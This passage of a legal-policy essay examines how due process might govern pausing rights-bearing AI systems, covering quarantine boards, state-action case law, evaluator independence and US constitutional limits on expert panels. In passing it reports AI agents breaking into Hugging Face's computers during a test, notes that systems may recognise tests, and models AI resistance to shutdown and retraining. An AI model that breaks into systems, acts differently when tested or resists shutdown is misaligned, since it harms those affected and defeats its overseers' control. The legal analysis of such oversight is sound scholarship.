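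No AI is a plausible candidate for such rights yet. Alexander and Simon suggest that an AI natural person might have to reason, act autonomously, maintain one identity over time, make and keep promises, and perhaps be conscious. They judge that current language models fall short. One model runs as a vast number of short-lived instances, so it is unclear which would be the person. Scientists also have no agreed test for consciousness.

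Alexander and Simon plan for rights-bearing AI because someone may build it whether or not that is wise. They also think rights could make shutdown easier. In a formal model called the off-switch game, a system's willingness to let people switch it off depends on what it expects to lose. A system that expects deletion has more reason to resist than one with a legal guarantee that the shutdown is reversible. The guarantee helps only if the system believes it. Alexander and Simon leave the full argument to a companion paper.

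### Quarantine first, then a board

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* starts from a right to "continuity of existence", which would protect a system's persistent identity and forbid deleting it. According to Alexander and Simon, a suspension that preserves the weights and state leaves this right intact and restricts only the system's liberty, as quarantine restricts a person's. They compare suspension to dreamless sleep without aging. A government that must use the least restrictive means of protecting people could therefore justify suspension in almost every dangerous case, but deletion would be much harder to justify.

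They sketch a procedure for systems that have not yet done serious harm:

1. **Detection.** A trusted AI with no rights of its own monitors the others, which also promise to report dangerous changes in themselves.
2. **Quarantine.** When a system meets set indicators of risk, the trusted AI disables it temporarily.
3. **Hearing.** A board of humans and AI persons restores the system or keeps it suspended. An agent represents the system and can appeal.
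4. **Review.** The suspension comes up for review at regular intervals, perhaps with the burden on the government to justify continuing it. A panel of experts also reviews the whole arrangement, and anyone affected can challenge it in court. A specialized agency might run it.

A system that had already done serious harm would go to trial after its quarantine. The burden of proof would be higher, and the punishments might include deletion.

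Under this scheme, human experts never have the final say, but a machine initially decides whether to quarantine a system. The indicators that trigger quarantine would largely determine which systems are confined for a few days or weeks, and the paper doesn't say who would choose those indicators or who would appoint the board. Alexander and Simon concede that confining a system based on probabilities may be the most controversial part. They point to American precedents such as no-fly lists, scores that predict reoffending, and laws that keep some sex offenders confined after their sentences, but they cite a favorable Supreme Court ruling, *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), only for the last.

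Their test for personhood also creates a loophole. The test includes moral conduct, so they would probably deny personhood to a system that nobody could align with human values. Experts who wanted to pause a system could then remove its right to contest the pause by finding that it was hopelessly misaligned. Nebraska similarly argued in *Vitek* that its doctor's finding left Larry Jones with nothing to dispute. A legislature could close the loophole by keeping a system's status fixed until a separate proceeding changed it.

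Other writers would avoid the problem differently. Alexander and Simon describe a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein to give AI systems a kind of corporate personhood so that they can bargain and trade. Alexander and Simon think this raises no difficulty about off-switches, because governments can dissolve corporations. Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have suggested building systems whose main goal is to be turned off. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects that designing persons to place little value on their own lives arguably makes matters worse.

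### Would due process bind the developer?

Alexander and Simon write about governments and set aside disputes between private parties. They therefore leave out the most common case, in which a developer pauses its own model. Due process applies only if the pause counts as state action.

The leading case on private decisions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982). A committee of doctors at a private nursing home in New York City decided that two patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, needed less care than they were getting. The two patients sued on behalf of Medicaid patients across the state, seeking notice and a hearing before a home or its doctors moved or discharged them.

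Seven justices rejected the claim. A state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it coerced or strongly encouraged that decision, or if the private party used a power that traditionally belongs to the state alone. New York licensed and regulated the homes, and the Court accepted for the sake of argument that the state paid the medical expenses of more than 90% of their patients. This did not make the state responsible, because the decisions rested on doctors' judgments under "professional standards that are not established by the State." A developer whose engineers pause a model under the company's own safety policy is in much the same position as the nursing home.

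Commitment is a harder case, since locking someone up looks more like police work. William Spencer alleged that his doctor and a private Illinois hospital had confined him for five days and injected him with a drug despite his warning that he was allergic to it. State law allowed up to eight days of confinement before a hearing. In *Spencer v. Lee* (1989), the Seventh Circuit held that neither the doctor nor the hospital was a state actor. Judge Posner compared private commitment to a citizen's arrest and noted that families and private asylums had confined the mentally ill for centuries. Spencer could still sue under Illinois law for false imprisonment and malpractice.

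Four of the eleven judges disagreed at least in part. Judge Ripple accepted that the family's request and the patient's daily care were private. But he thought the doctor used the state's authority in signing the certificate, because nobody could have confined the patient without it. He called the certificate "a decision, not an opinion." Judge Cummings thought the majority had asked the wrong historical question. He focused on whether private citizens today have the same power as the state to confine people, and he thought they do not.

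Most federal appeals courts that have considered the issue agree with Posner. In *Rockwell v. Cape Cod Hospital* (1994), the First Circuit found that a private hospital and its doctors met none of three tests for state action. The Eighth Circuit ruled the same way in a case about a Mayo Clinic psychiatrist.

In the Second Circuit's *McGugan v. Aldana-Bernier* (2014), a woman said she had coughed through an overnight flight to New York and asked, with growing insistence, to change seats. She woke after landing to find three police officers beside her, and a private hospital then held her for six days. The judges reasoned that the state had empowered the hospital to commit her but had not compelled it to. They followed their court's earlier ruling, though they called the argument against it "by no means frivolous." Brooks makes that argument at length in *The Privatization of the Civil Commitment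 Process and the State Action Doctrine*.

The Ninth Circuit ruled the other way in *Rawson v. Recovery Innovations* (2020). Kenneth Rawson was detained for 55 days after allegedly talking to a bank teller about automatic weapons and mass murder. A private nonprofit held him for nearly all of that time in a building it leased on the grounds of a state hospital. Its staff used their own professional judgment, but the judges did not treat that as decisive. The staff needed a court's approval to keep him beyond the first 72 hours, state law required them to treat him, and they worked closely with the county prosecutor on the case for holding him longer. The judges considered these facts together and concluded that the staff were state actors.

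Applied to a rights-bearing AI, the cases suggest the following:

| How the pause comes about | Would due process apply? |
|---|---|
| The developer's engineers stop the system under company policy | Probably not, under *Blum* |
| A statute lets private experts order a pause but does not require one | Disputed; less likely under *Spencer* and *McGugan*, more likely under *Rawson* if officials are closely involved |
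| A statute requires the developer to pause whenever its experts find a stated level of risk | Probably, because the state compels the pause |
| A government agency orders the pause | Yes |

A suspension can also be partly the government's decision and partly a company's, as when Anthropic extended Commerce's order on Claude Fable 5 to American users. If the model had held rights, its lawyer would have had to argue that the government had in effect compelled that extension too.

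A system that could not invoke due process against its developer might have other claims. If state law treated it as a natural person, switching it off without legal authority could resemble false imprisonment. Developers would then need a statute allowing them to switch the system off, which the system could challenge. Posner noted that Spencer could have challenged the Illinois law in this way, for allowing eight days without a hearing, even though the doctor who used it was a private person. The Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery, which binds private parties as well as governments, would raise the more basic question of how a company could own such a system at all.

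### Parent, guardian or prison?

If due process applied, the amount of procedure required would depend partly on how much judges trusted the developer's motives. In *Parham*, they trusted parents. A developer is like a parent in that it made the system and knows its history. But parents decide for children because children lack judgment, and a system that met Alexander and Simon's criteria would reason and keep promises like an adult. Parents who apply to a hospital are also supposed to be seeking help for the child, while a developer that pauses a dangerous system mainly wants to protect other people.

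The company's financial interests complicate the comparison with a parent. A company that pauses a profitable model loses revenue, so the pause is some evidence that it sincerely believes the model is dangerous. A pause looks more suspicious if the model costs more to run than it earns, or if its answers have embarrassed the company.

A legislature could instead make the developer a kind of guardian, legally bound to look after the system's interests. The Supreme Court trusted Georgia's child welfare department partly because it had such a duty. Justice Brennan's objection would still apply, since a duty to act well does not prove that anyone has done so. Better evidence would be the developer's record of how often it had restored paused systems, how long that took, and whether it had ever stopped one to save money. Even a well-meaning guardian may leave a ward waiting, as J.R. waited in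 a Georgia hospital for a foster home.

The prison analogy fits the purpose of a safety pause best, because a prison confines people partly to protect others. In *Vitek*, the trial court accepted that Nebraska did not use hospital transfers for administrative convenience, and Jones still won the right to an adversary hearing. A developer in the same position would therefore have to provide a hearing even if it acted in good faith, though the person conducting the hearing might work for the developer. A system paused on a prediction would have a stronger claim to a hearing than Jones did, because he had been convicted of a crime and the system would have had no trial.

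In other ways the AI system's claim is weaker than Jones's, since he faced compulsory behavior modification and the stigma of a mental hospital. According to Alexander and Simon, a system that is only suspended feels nothing. Its claim becomes much stronger if the developer plans to use the pause for retraining, which they compare to compulsory psychiatric treatment.

The Supreme Court let a doctor decide on commitment for children with parents and for wards of the state, but in both situations the stated purpose was to help the child. That reasoning gives little support for suspending an AI system to protect the public from it.

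### Which parts of the decision are technical?

Suppose an AI agent that schedules deliveries breaks into a supplier's computers. Before pausing it, someone has to decide what it did, what it is likely to do next, and whether that risk is acceptable.

Engineers can establish much of what an AI system did by reading its logs. But whether it had permission may depend on an email from a manager, which a judge can read as well as an engineer can.

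Predicting what the system will do is more technical, and here the experts have an advantage over psychiatrists. They can run the same model a thousand times on similar tasks and count the break-ins. Forty would be evidence of a 4% rate under test conditions. The rate may differ outside the test, especially if the system can recognize a test. An opponent with technical help should be able to question the experts about this, for the same reason that Justice White wanted someone to question Nebraska's psychiatrists.

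Knowledge of machine learning is not enough to decide whether 4% is too much. The agent may be delivering medicine to hospitals, so stopping it has risks too. Experts could estimate that cutting off its internet access might reduce the rate to 1%, but someone would still have to decide whether 1% was tolerable. An expert who recommends a pause has chosen a threshold, perhaps without saying so. In Alexander and Simon's scheme, whoever wrote the risk indicators would have made that choice in advance for every system.

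Unless the law sets both a threshold for danger and a standard of proof, experts who decide whether to suspend an AI system would also be deciding how much danger society should accept. A legislature could set an explicit threshold, for instance by requiring a pause for any system that breaks into outside computers in more than 2% of tests. It would also have to specify how certain the experts must be. For civil commitment, *Addington v. Texas* requires clear and convincing evidence. Experts would then only have to apply these standards, and their finding might reasonably settle most of the case, provided that someone could challenge it.

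### Who would speak for the system?

A suspended system cannot attend its own hearing. Alexander and Simon would let each AI person name an agent in advance, either a human or another AI, and the government would keep a register of these agents. If a system had not named one, the committee reviewing its case would appoint one. But an agent who depends on the committee for future appointments may be reluctant to annoy it. Walter Harper's case shows the risk of giving a prisoner helpers who work for the institution, since most of his advisers said nothing at his hearings. The independent assistance that Justice Powell required in *Vitek* would be a better model, and for an AI it would have to include someone able to check the experts' tests.

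The developer may be a poor spokesman for the system, even if the government orders the pause and both want the order lifted. The developer might accept retraining to return to the market quickly, while the system might regard retraining as worse than waiting.

Alexander and Simon also suggest letting the system take part from inside a virtual environment, where security allows. That would let it answer the evidence, but the people who think it dangerous would have to keep running it. If it is good at persuasion, letting it speak to the board may be one of the risks. Written questions through the agent would be safer, but would also require running the system for a while.

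### One hundred proposed pauses

The Mathews test compares procedures, so it helps to compare three. All the numbers in this example are invented.

In a hypothetical case, officials propose to pause 100 AI systems that have rights. Seventy meet the legal standard of danger and 30 do not. On the first day, experts approve pauses for 66 of the dangerous systems and, by mistake, for 12 of the others. A court needs 30 days to hold its hearings. It rejects 7 of the 12 mistaken pauses, but also 3 of the 66 justified ones. It does not catch the 4 dangerous systems that the experts missed. Its decisions are the same whether the systems are running or paused before the hearings. All the cases come up for review after 180 days.

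| Procedure | Days of mistaken suspension | Days of dangerous running |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 2,160 | 720 |
| Court hearing first | 750 | 3,150 |
| Pause on the experts' finding, then a court hearing | 1,110 | 1,170 |

The figures are total days across all the systems. In the last row, for example, 7 systems lose 30 days each by mistake and 5 lose all 180, for a total of 1,110 days.

Holding the hearing first does badly because all 70 dangerous systems run for a month. Pausing systems first adds 360 days of mistaken suspension but avoids 1,980 days of dangerous systems running, a trade most people would accept.

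The choice between a later hearing and no hearing is closer. A later hearing prevents 1,050 days of mistaken suspension but adds 450 days of dangerous systems running. If a day of a dangerous system running is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a day of mistaken suspension, it is better to let the experts decide alone. For a system that could attack a power grid, the ratio might be in the thousands.

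This result is uncomfortable for anyone who favors hearings, but it depends entirely on the 3 dangerous systems that the court frees by mistake. If the court freed none, the later hearing would nearly halve the mistaken suspensions without reducing safety. A court could get closer to that by restoring systems it was unsure about with restrictions, or by keeping them paused while the government appealed.

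The Mathews test also weighs what the system loses, and here Alexander and Simon's reasoning weakens the case for their own procedure. If a pause is no worse than sleep, the private interest is small, which justifies less procedure. They probably underestimate the loss. A system paused for six months could miss the chance to finish its work or keep a promise, even if it felt nothing. Because that loss grows over time, the test could allow a three-day pause based on the experts' finding alone but require a full hearing for a year-long pause.

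### If a hearing beforehand is too dangerous

An adversary hearing normally starts with notice, which could give a dangerous system time to copy itself or destroy evidence. For a capable system with internet access, this is a convincing reason for pausing it before the hearing. American law already lets officials act before a hearing in an emergency. Posner gave the same reason for private commitment in *Spencer*, observing that a suicidal patient might die while his family waited for a court order.

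The objection does not apply to every pause. Giving notice would do little harm when a system is running in a sealed test environment at the time the experts report a problem, or when it has been declining slowly for months without worrying anyone enough to act.

Even in an emergency, a judge could review the experts' evidence without telling the system, as judges do when police request a search warrant, and this might take only an hour. This review cannot replace the later hearing, because a judge who hears only one side will miss mistakes that an opponent would find. The danger of giving notice does not justify skipping that hearing, because the system is already off by then. Posner, who ruled against Spencer, thought that a power to commit people without a reasonably prompt hearing would be "monstrous".

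### When a pause never ends

Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion. To prevent this, they suggest that the government might have to show at each review that no new technique could make the system safe without harming its autonomy. It might also have to spend a certain amount each year looking for such a technique.

Storage also matters. Alexander and Simon cite Anthropic's commitment to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This shows that preserving weights is affordable, but an AI with rights would need more. By their definition, its state must be preserved too, and it would need some protection if the company went bankrupt.

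Retraining that changed an AI system's values enough to make it safe might produce a different system, and restarting that one would not restore the original. The original system would need a say in which repairs were acceptable.

The hardest case is a system that stays dangerous for decades while researchers find no remedy. Commitment law offers it little protection, since judges can keep recommitting a patient who still meets the legal conditions, as judges in Virginia did. A fixed expiry date would prevent an endless pause, but it would also release a system that everyone agreed was dangerous. The system could run in an environment sealed off from the outside world, as Alexander and Simon suggest, if that environment were secure enough. Otherwise it would remain off, and regular reviews could only require the government to prove each time that the system was still too dangerous to restart.

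## How independent of the developer would those experts have to be?

The cases on hospital and prison staff suggest that an AI with rights could not disqualify an expert just for working for its developer. Its lawyer would need a more specific objection, such as that the expert had recommended the suspension or stood to gain financially from it. Salaried hospital doctors can usually avoid having a financial interest in the decision, but staff at AI companies often cannot, because they may own shares whose value depends on whether a major model stays in service.

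Independence also matters under present law, even though the AI has no right to a neutral factfinder, because the public depends on someone to notice that a system is dangerous and report it honestly.

### A developer can be biased either way

A developer may leave a dangerous system running because it earns money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings in $2 million a day and engineers must pause it for 30 days to fix a fault. The pause would cost $60 million. Without it, there is a 1% chance that the model causes $20 billion of damage, an expected harm of $200 million, so the pause is worthwhile. But if the victims could recover only $1 billion from the developer, the developer's expected loss is $10 million, so it does better financially by leaving the model on.

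The same developer may pause a harmless system to protect its own business. Suppose an older model that earns $10,000 a day has insulted a senator, and the company expects the bad publicity to cost it $5 million. A 30-day pause would cost only $300,000, so the company has good reason to order one even if its engineers find nothing dangerous. Today such a pause mainly inconveniences customers, but an AI with rights would also lose a month of activity because it had embarrassed its owner.

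It is hard to correct one bias without adding to the other. A company that paid its safety staff a bonus for every pause would offset the incentive to protect revenue, but it would also give them the kind of incentive that disqualified the mayor in *Tumey*.

Outside experts have mixed incentives too. An evaluator who wants to be hired again may go easy on the developer. But an evaluator who clears a model that later causes a disaster will be blamed, while few people will notice if a harmless model stays suspended too long. Hiday saw a similar pressure on psychiatrists, who felt responsible for patients after release. There is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out.

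### Five possible decision-makers

The table rates five candidates on their independence from the developer and on whether they could make a sound decision. "Power to refuse" means the power to reject both a request to pause a system, as the doctor in *Parham* could refuse to admit a child, and a request to keep one running. The ratings describe how such bodies usually work, but a particular contract or statute could change a rating.

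| | Developer's safety staff | Board committee | Embedded evaluator or paid auditor | Government technical panel | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Weak: the company hires them | Weak: directors choose from among themselves | Weak: the company chooses | Strong: officials choose | Strong |
| Pay | Weak: salary and often shares | Mixed: directors' fees, perhaps shares | Weak if the company pays, better if a common fund does | Strong: public money | Strong: public money |
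| Removal | Weak: the company can dismiss them | Mixed: fellow directors can replace them | Weak: the company can end the contract | Mixed: safe from the company, but not from politicians | Strong: federal judges serve for life |
| Prior involvement | Weak: may have built or approved the system | Mixed: may have approved its release | Mixed: may have cleared it earlier | Mixed: may have started the investigation | Strong |
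| Access to evidence | Strong | Mixed: relies on staff | Mixed: depends on the contract | Mixed: depends on its legal powers | Mixed: sees mainly what the parties present |
| Power to refuse | Weak: managers can overrule them | Strong if its charter binds managers | Weak: usually only advises | Weak if it only advises | Strong |
| Written reasons | Weak: usually internal | Weak: usually internal | Mixed: the company may redact them | Mixed: depends on the statute | Strong |
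| Outside review | Weak | Weak | Weak | Mixed: courts can review a binding order | Strong: appeal |

The safety staff know the most about the system but are the least independent of the developer, and the reverse is true of the court. The judges in *Rennie* faced much the same choice, between hospital staff who had watched a patient for months and an outside psychiatrist.

The government panel's ratings also depend on who wants the pause. The panel is an outsider if the developer wants it, but if the panel's own agency does, the panel works for the party seeking to suspend the AI. In that case, its independence from the developer does little to reassure the developer or the AI.

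### Inside the company

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has unusually clear power for a company body. It can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's present terms date from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and reached agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and its chair cannot be a voting member of the company's board. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider its mission and not its shareholders' profits.

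These terms protect the chair's independence fairly well, but the Foundation received about 26% of the company's shares in the restructuring. Even a committee member who owns no shares is responsible for an institution that loses money if a profitable model stays off the market. In *Ward*, responsibility for a village's budget was enough to disqualify a mayor. The Foundation could answer that it exists to make AI safe and that its directors, unlike the mayor, have a legal duty to put safety first.

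The terms also expressly mention only the power to halt a release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so halting a release would not have prevented the break-in. The committee might be able to require a pause in internal testing as a safety measure, but its authority to do so is less clear.

The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so each company can decide whether its committee may stop a model or only receive reports.

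Safety staff are in a weaker position than directors because they can lose their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and the public facts do not show who is right. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If they are, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder even if OpenAI had a good reason for them.

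### Evaluators whom the developer chooses

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should increase AI capabilities more slowly. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists three steps he proposed. In the first, each leading AI company would give independent evaluators ongoing access to check its safety practices, report incidents and assess its models and training. Anthropic committed to this step, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

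Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's", including watching models in training and questioning staff. The evaluators can assess the company, verify that it keeps its commitments and report incidents. Anthropic mentions no power to order a pause, and it says it remains responsible for the safety of its models. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

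Accenture's financial ties to Anthropic weaken its independence as an evaluator. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's evaluation work for now, although it hopes that government or pooled money will eventually replace this. The two firms also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose more than its evaluation fee if it angers Anthropic. In an open letter, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

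That letter, which has more than 200 signatories including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, also calls for broad access, protection from retaliation and independent control of findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* shows why control of findings became a dispute. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish.

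By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking to approve whole reports, but it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

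The companies are reasonably concerned about trade secrets, since an evaluator with an employee's access could carry valuable methods to a rival. But the evaluator may need the same information to judge how dangerous a model is. If Anthropic removed a paragraph on how it trained a model, readers might not be able to tell whether the company was protecting a secret or hiding a fault. A third party who saw both the full and redacted versions could decide which redactions were justified.

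Besides money, the need for access can put pressure on experts. METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but they told Reuters that some of their choices in drafting, editing and redacting the report reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

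That is good evidence of a pressure that different funding would not remove. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which METR and other nonprofits would fund their own work, but the nonprofits would still need the company's permission to enter. A legal right of access would help more, because an evaluator could then publish a harsh report without risking its access for the next investigation.

An evaluator with no ties to the developer could also make an honest but wrong prediction about a model's behavior, because independence does not make a weak test accurate. Alex Mallen, a Redwood researcher, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings where researchers test a model.

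### Accords, registers and audit rules

Under the White House accord, companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Reuters reports that the accord is one page long and does not explain how auditors should carry out their reviews. It therefore does little to settle how auditors are appointed, paid or removed, and a company that signed it can still choose its own auditor.

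The version of California's AB 1405 that the state Assembly passed in 2025 would have AI auditors enroll with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. A register could make it easier to exclude dishonest auditors. But honest ones may still depend too heavily on their clients if companies choose and pay them, and the registration scheme would not let auditors pause a model.

Anthropic supported transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). The Decoder reports that by June 2026 Amodei no longer considered such measures enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks. He compared this to aircraft inspection. Under his proposal, the outsiders would test the model and the agency would decide what to do about the result.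 His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

A government agency would also need a right to see the evidence. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 does not provide one, because its arrangement is voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes it as continuing the Biden administration's 2023 approach.

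### The European rule on experts

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act requires the experts on its scientific panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They must act impartially and may not seek or take instructions from anyone. Each expert must publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office must manage conflicts of interest.

This protects the panel from industry influence much better than a contract with Anthropic or OpenAI protects an evaluator. It protects the panel less from the European Commission, which selects its members for renewable two-year terms. An expert who wants another term may hesitate to criticize the Commission, even though the Commission is not allowed to give the experts instructions.

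The panel can only advise, so EU law can make its experts independent without having to settle how voters could remove an expert who had the final say.

### Can American law give a private evaluator the last word?

A company can promise by contract to pause its model whenever an evaluator tells it to. Congress would find it harder to impose this on companies that have not agreed, because the Constitution limits how far private bodies can exercise government power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors.

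*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) shows what a private body may do. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies to fund service for rural areas, schools and people with low incomes. A private nonprofit estimates how much money the program will need each quarter, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the charge. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the nonprofit was in effect setting a tax.

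Six justices disagreed. Justice Kagan reasoned that the nonprofit only advised the FCC, which made the decisions. The FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates, though its rules treat an estimate as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. On this reasoning, an agency can rely heavily on a private body as long as it keeps real control.

Congress could use the same structure for AI. A private evaluator would test a model and recommend a pause, which would take effect only if an agency adopted it. For a dangerous system, Congress might prefer that the evaluator's finding stop the model immediately and that the agency have 14 days to restore it. The private evaluator's decision would then be the only one in force for up to two weeks, and *Consumers' Research* does not clearly allow that.

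Business ties would make such a law harder to defend. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is not exclusive, so Accenture could also evaluate Anthropic's competitors. If a statute let Accenture pause one of those competitors' models, the competitor could cite *Carter Coal* and *Gibson v. Berryhill*, in which optometrists had tried to take away their rivals' licenses.

### A panel under a secretary

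Congress could instead make the experts government officers. The Constitution requires the President to nominate principal officers and the Senate to confirm them. The head of a department can appoint inferior officers, but someone above them must supervise their work.

In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court considered the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer medical experts. Most private health insurers must cover the services the panel rates highly, at no charge to the patient. Employers who objected to covering HIV prevention drugs argued that the experts had too much power for people the Senate had not confirmed.

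The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the experts were inferior officers because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could remove them at will and could block their recommendations before insurers had to follow them. The statute called for the panel to be independent and, as far as practicable, "not subject to political pressure". Kavanaugh read this as compatible with the secretary's control. On his reading, the experts could form their own judgment, but the secretary did not have to accept it.

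The secretary had already used this kind of control. Less than three weeks before the ruling, Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of a different expert panel, which advised on vaccines.

Under *Braidwood*, the members of an AI panel could probably make binding findings without Senate confirmation if the Secretary of Commerce could remove them and review their findings. The secretary would have little time to review an emergency pause before it took effect. But in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court solved a similar problem with patent judges by letting the head of the patent office review decisions they had already made. The power to lift a pause at any time might therefore give the secretary enough control.

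### A commission that the President cannot dismiss

For most of a century, Congress could also give power to a commission whose members the President could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court allowed this for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

The U.S. Supreme Court largely eliminated that option in June 2026 with *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that the Commission exercised executive power, so the President had to be able to remove its members at will. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

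A federal AI commission that could investigate companies and order models paused would almost certainly exercise executive power too. Congress could require the commissioners to be technical experts with no shares in AI companies, but it could not prevent the President from dismissing them because he disagreed with their decisions about which models to pause.

The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect the Federal Reserve or the judges of specialized courts outside the regular federal judiciary. An agency with no executive power may also fall outside the rule, so Congress might still protect a panel that only publishes findings.

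The ruling could also affect experts who do not head a commission. Government AI testers are often ordinary civil servants, and other laws protect them from arbitrary dismissal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said that the Court described the President's power over his subordinates very broadly and named no exception for civil servants. She added that other precedents still protect them.

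### Independent of the company, answerable to the President

Under these rulings, Congress can make experts independent of an AI company much more easily than of elected officials. Roberts saw presidential control as an advantage because voters can hold one person responsible. According to the Court's official summary, freedom from presidential oversight "does not deliver us to a promised land of technocratic governance". It often makes an agency more subservient to Congress instead.

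That argument is strongest on the question of how much risk to accept. Technical knowledge cannot settle that question, and if the choice is a bad one, voters can remove a President but not an evaluator.

The argument is weaker when the question is what the model did. Suppose a panel finds that an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the developer's chief executive calls the White House, and the secretary lifts the pause. The secretary may have decided that the benefits justify the risk, which is a political judgment that voters can assess. But if the secretary replaces the panel with experts who deny the break-in happened, voters may never get the facts they need to judge the decision.

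Political control can also work against a company. A President who was angry with a developer could press for a pause and replace any expert who found the model safe. It can also be hard to tell whether experts influenced a decision. When Congress asked about the technical analysis for Commerce's order on Claude Fable 5, the official responsible pointed to another office.

Congress could reduce this problem without taking away the President's power. It could set the threshold of acceptable risk by statute, require the panel to publish its findings, and require the secretary to give written reasons for rejecting them. The secretary would still decide, and a court could review the reasons. Experts could still be dismissed, but it would be harder to do so without anyone noticing what they had found.

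An AI with rights might demand more than that. *Parham* required the doctor to be free to refuse admission, and an official who could be dismissed for refusing a pause is only partly free to refuse one. The AI's lawyer could argue that due process requires protection from removal, while the government would reply that *Slaughter* forbids such protection for anyone who exercises executive power. The government would have the stronger argument under current law, because courts have rarely required job security for internal decision-makers and have usually wanted proof of actual interference.

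Ordinary federal judges avoid the conflict because the Constitution gives them life tenure and protects their salaries. Federal rules of evidence already let them appoint their own technical expert, which would make them less dependent on the developer's witnesses. A specialized AI court might decide faster, but if Congress gave its judges fixed terms instead of life tenure, their protection from dismissal would depend on a question that *Slaughter* left open.
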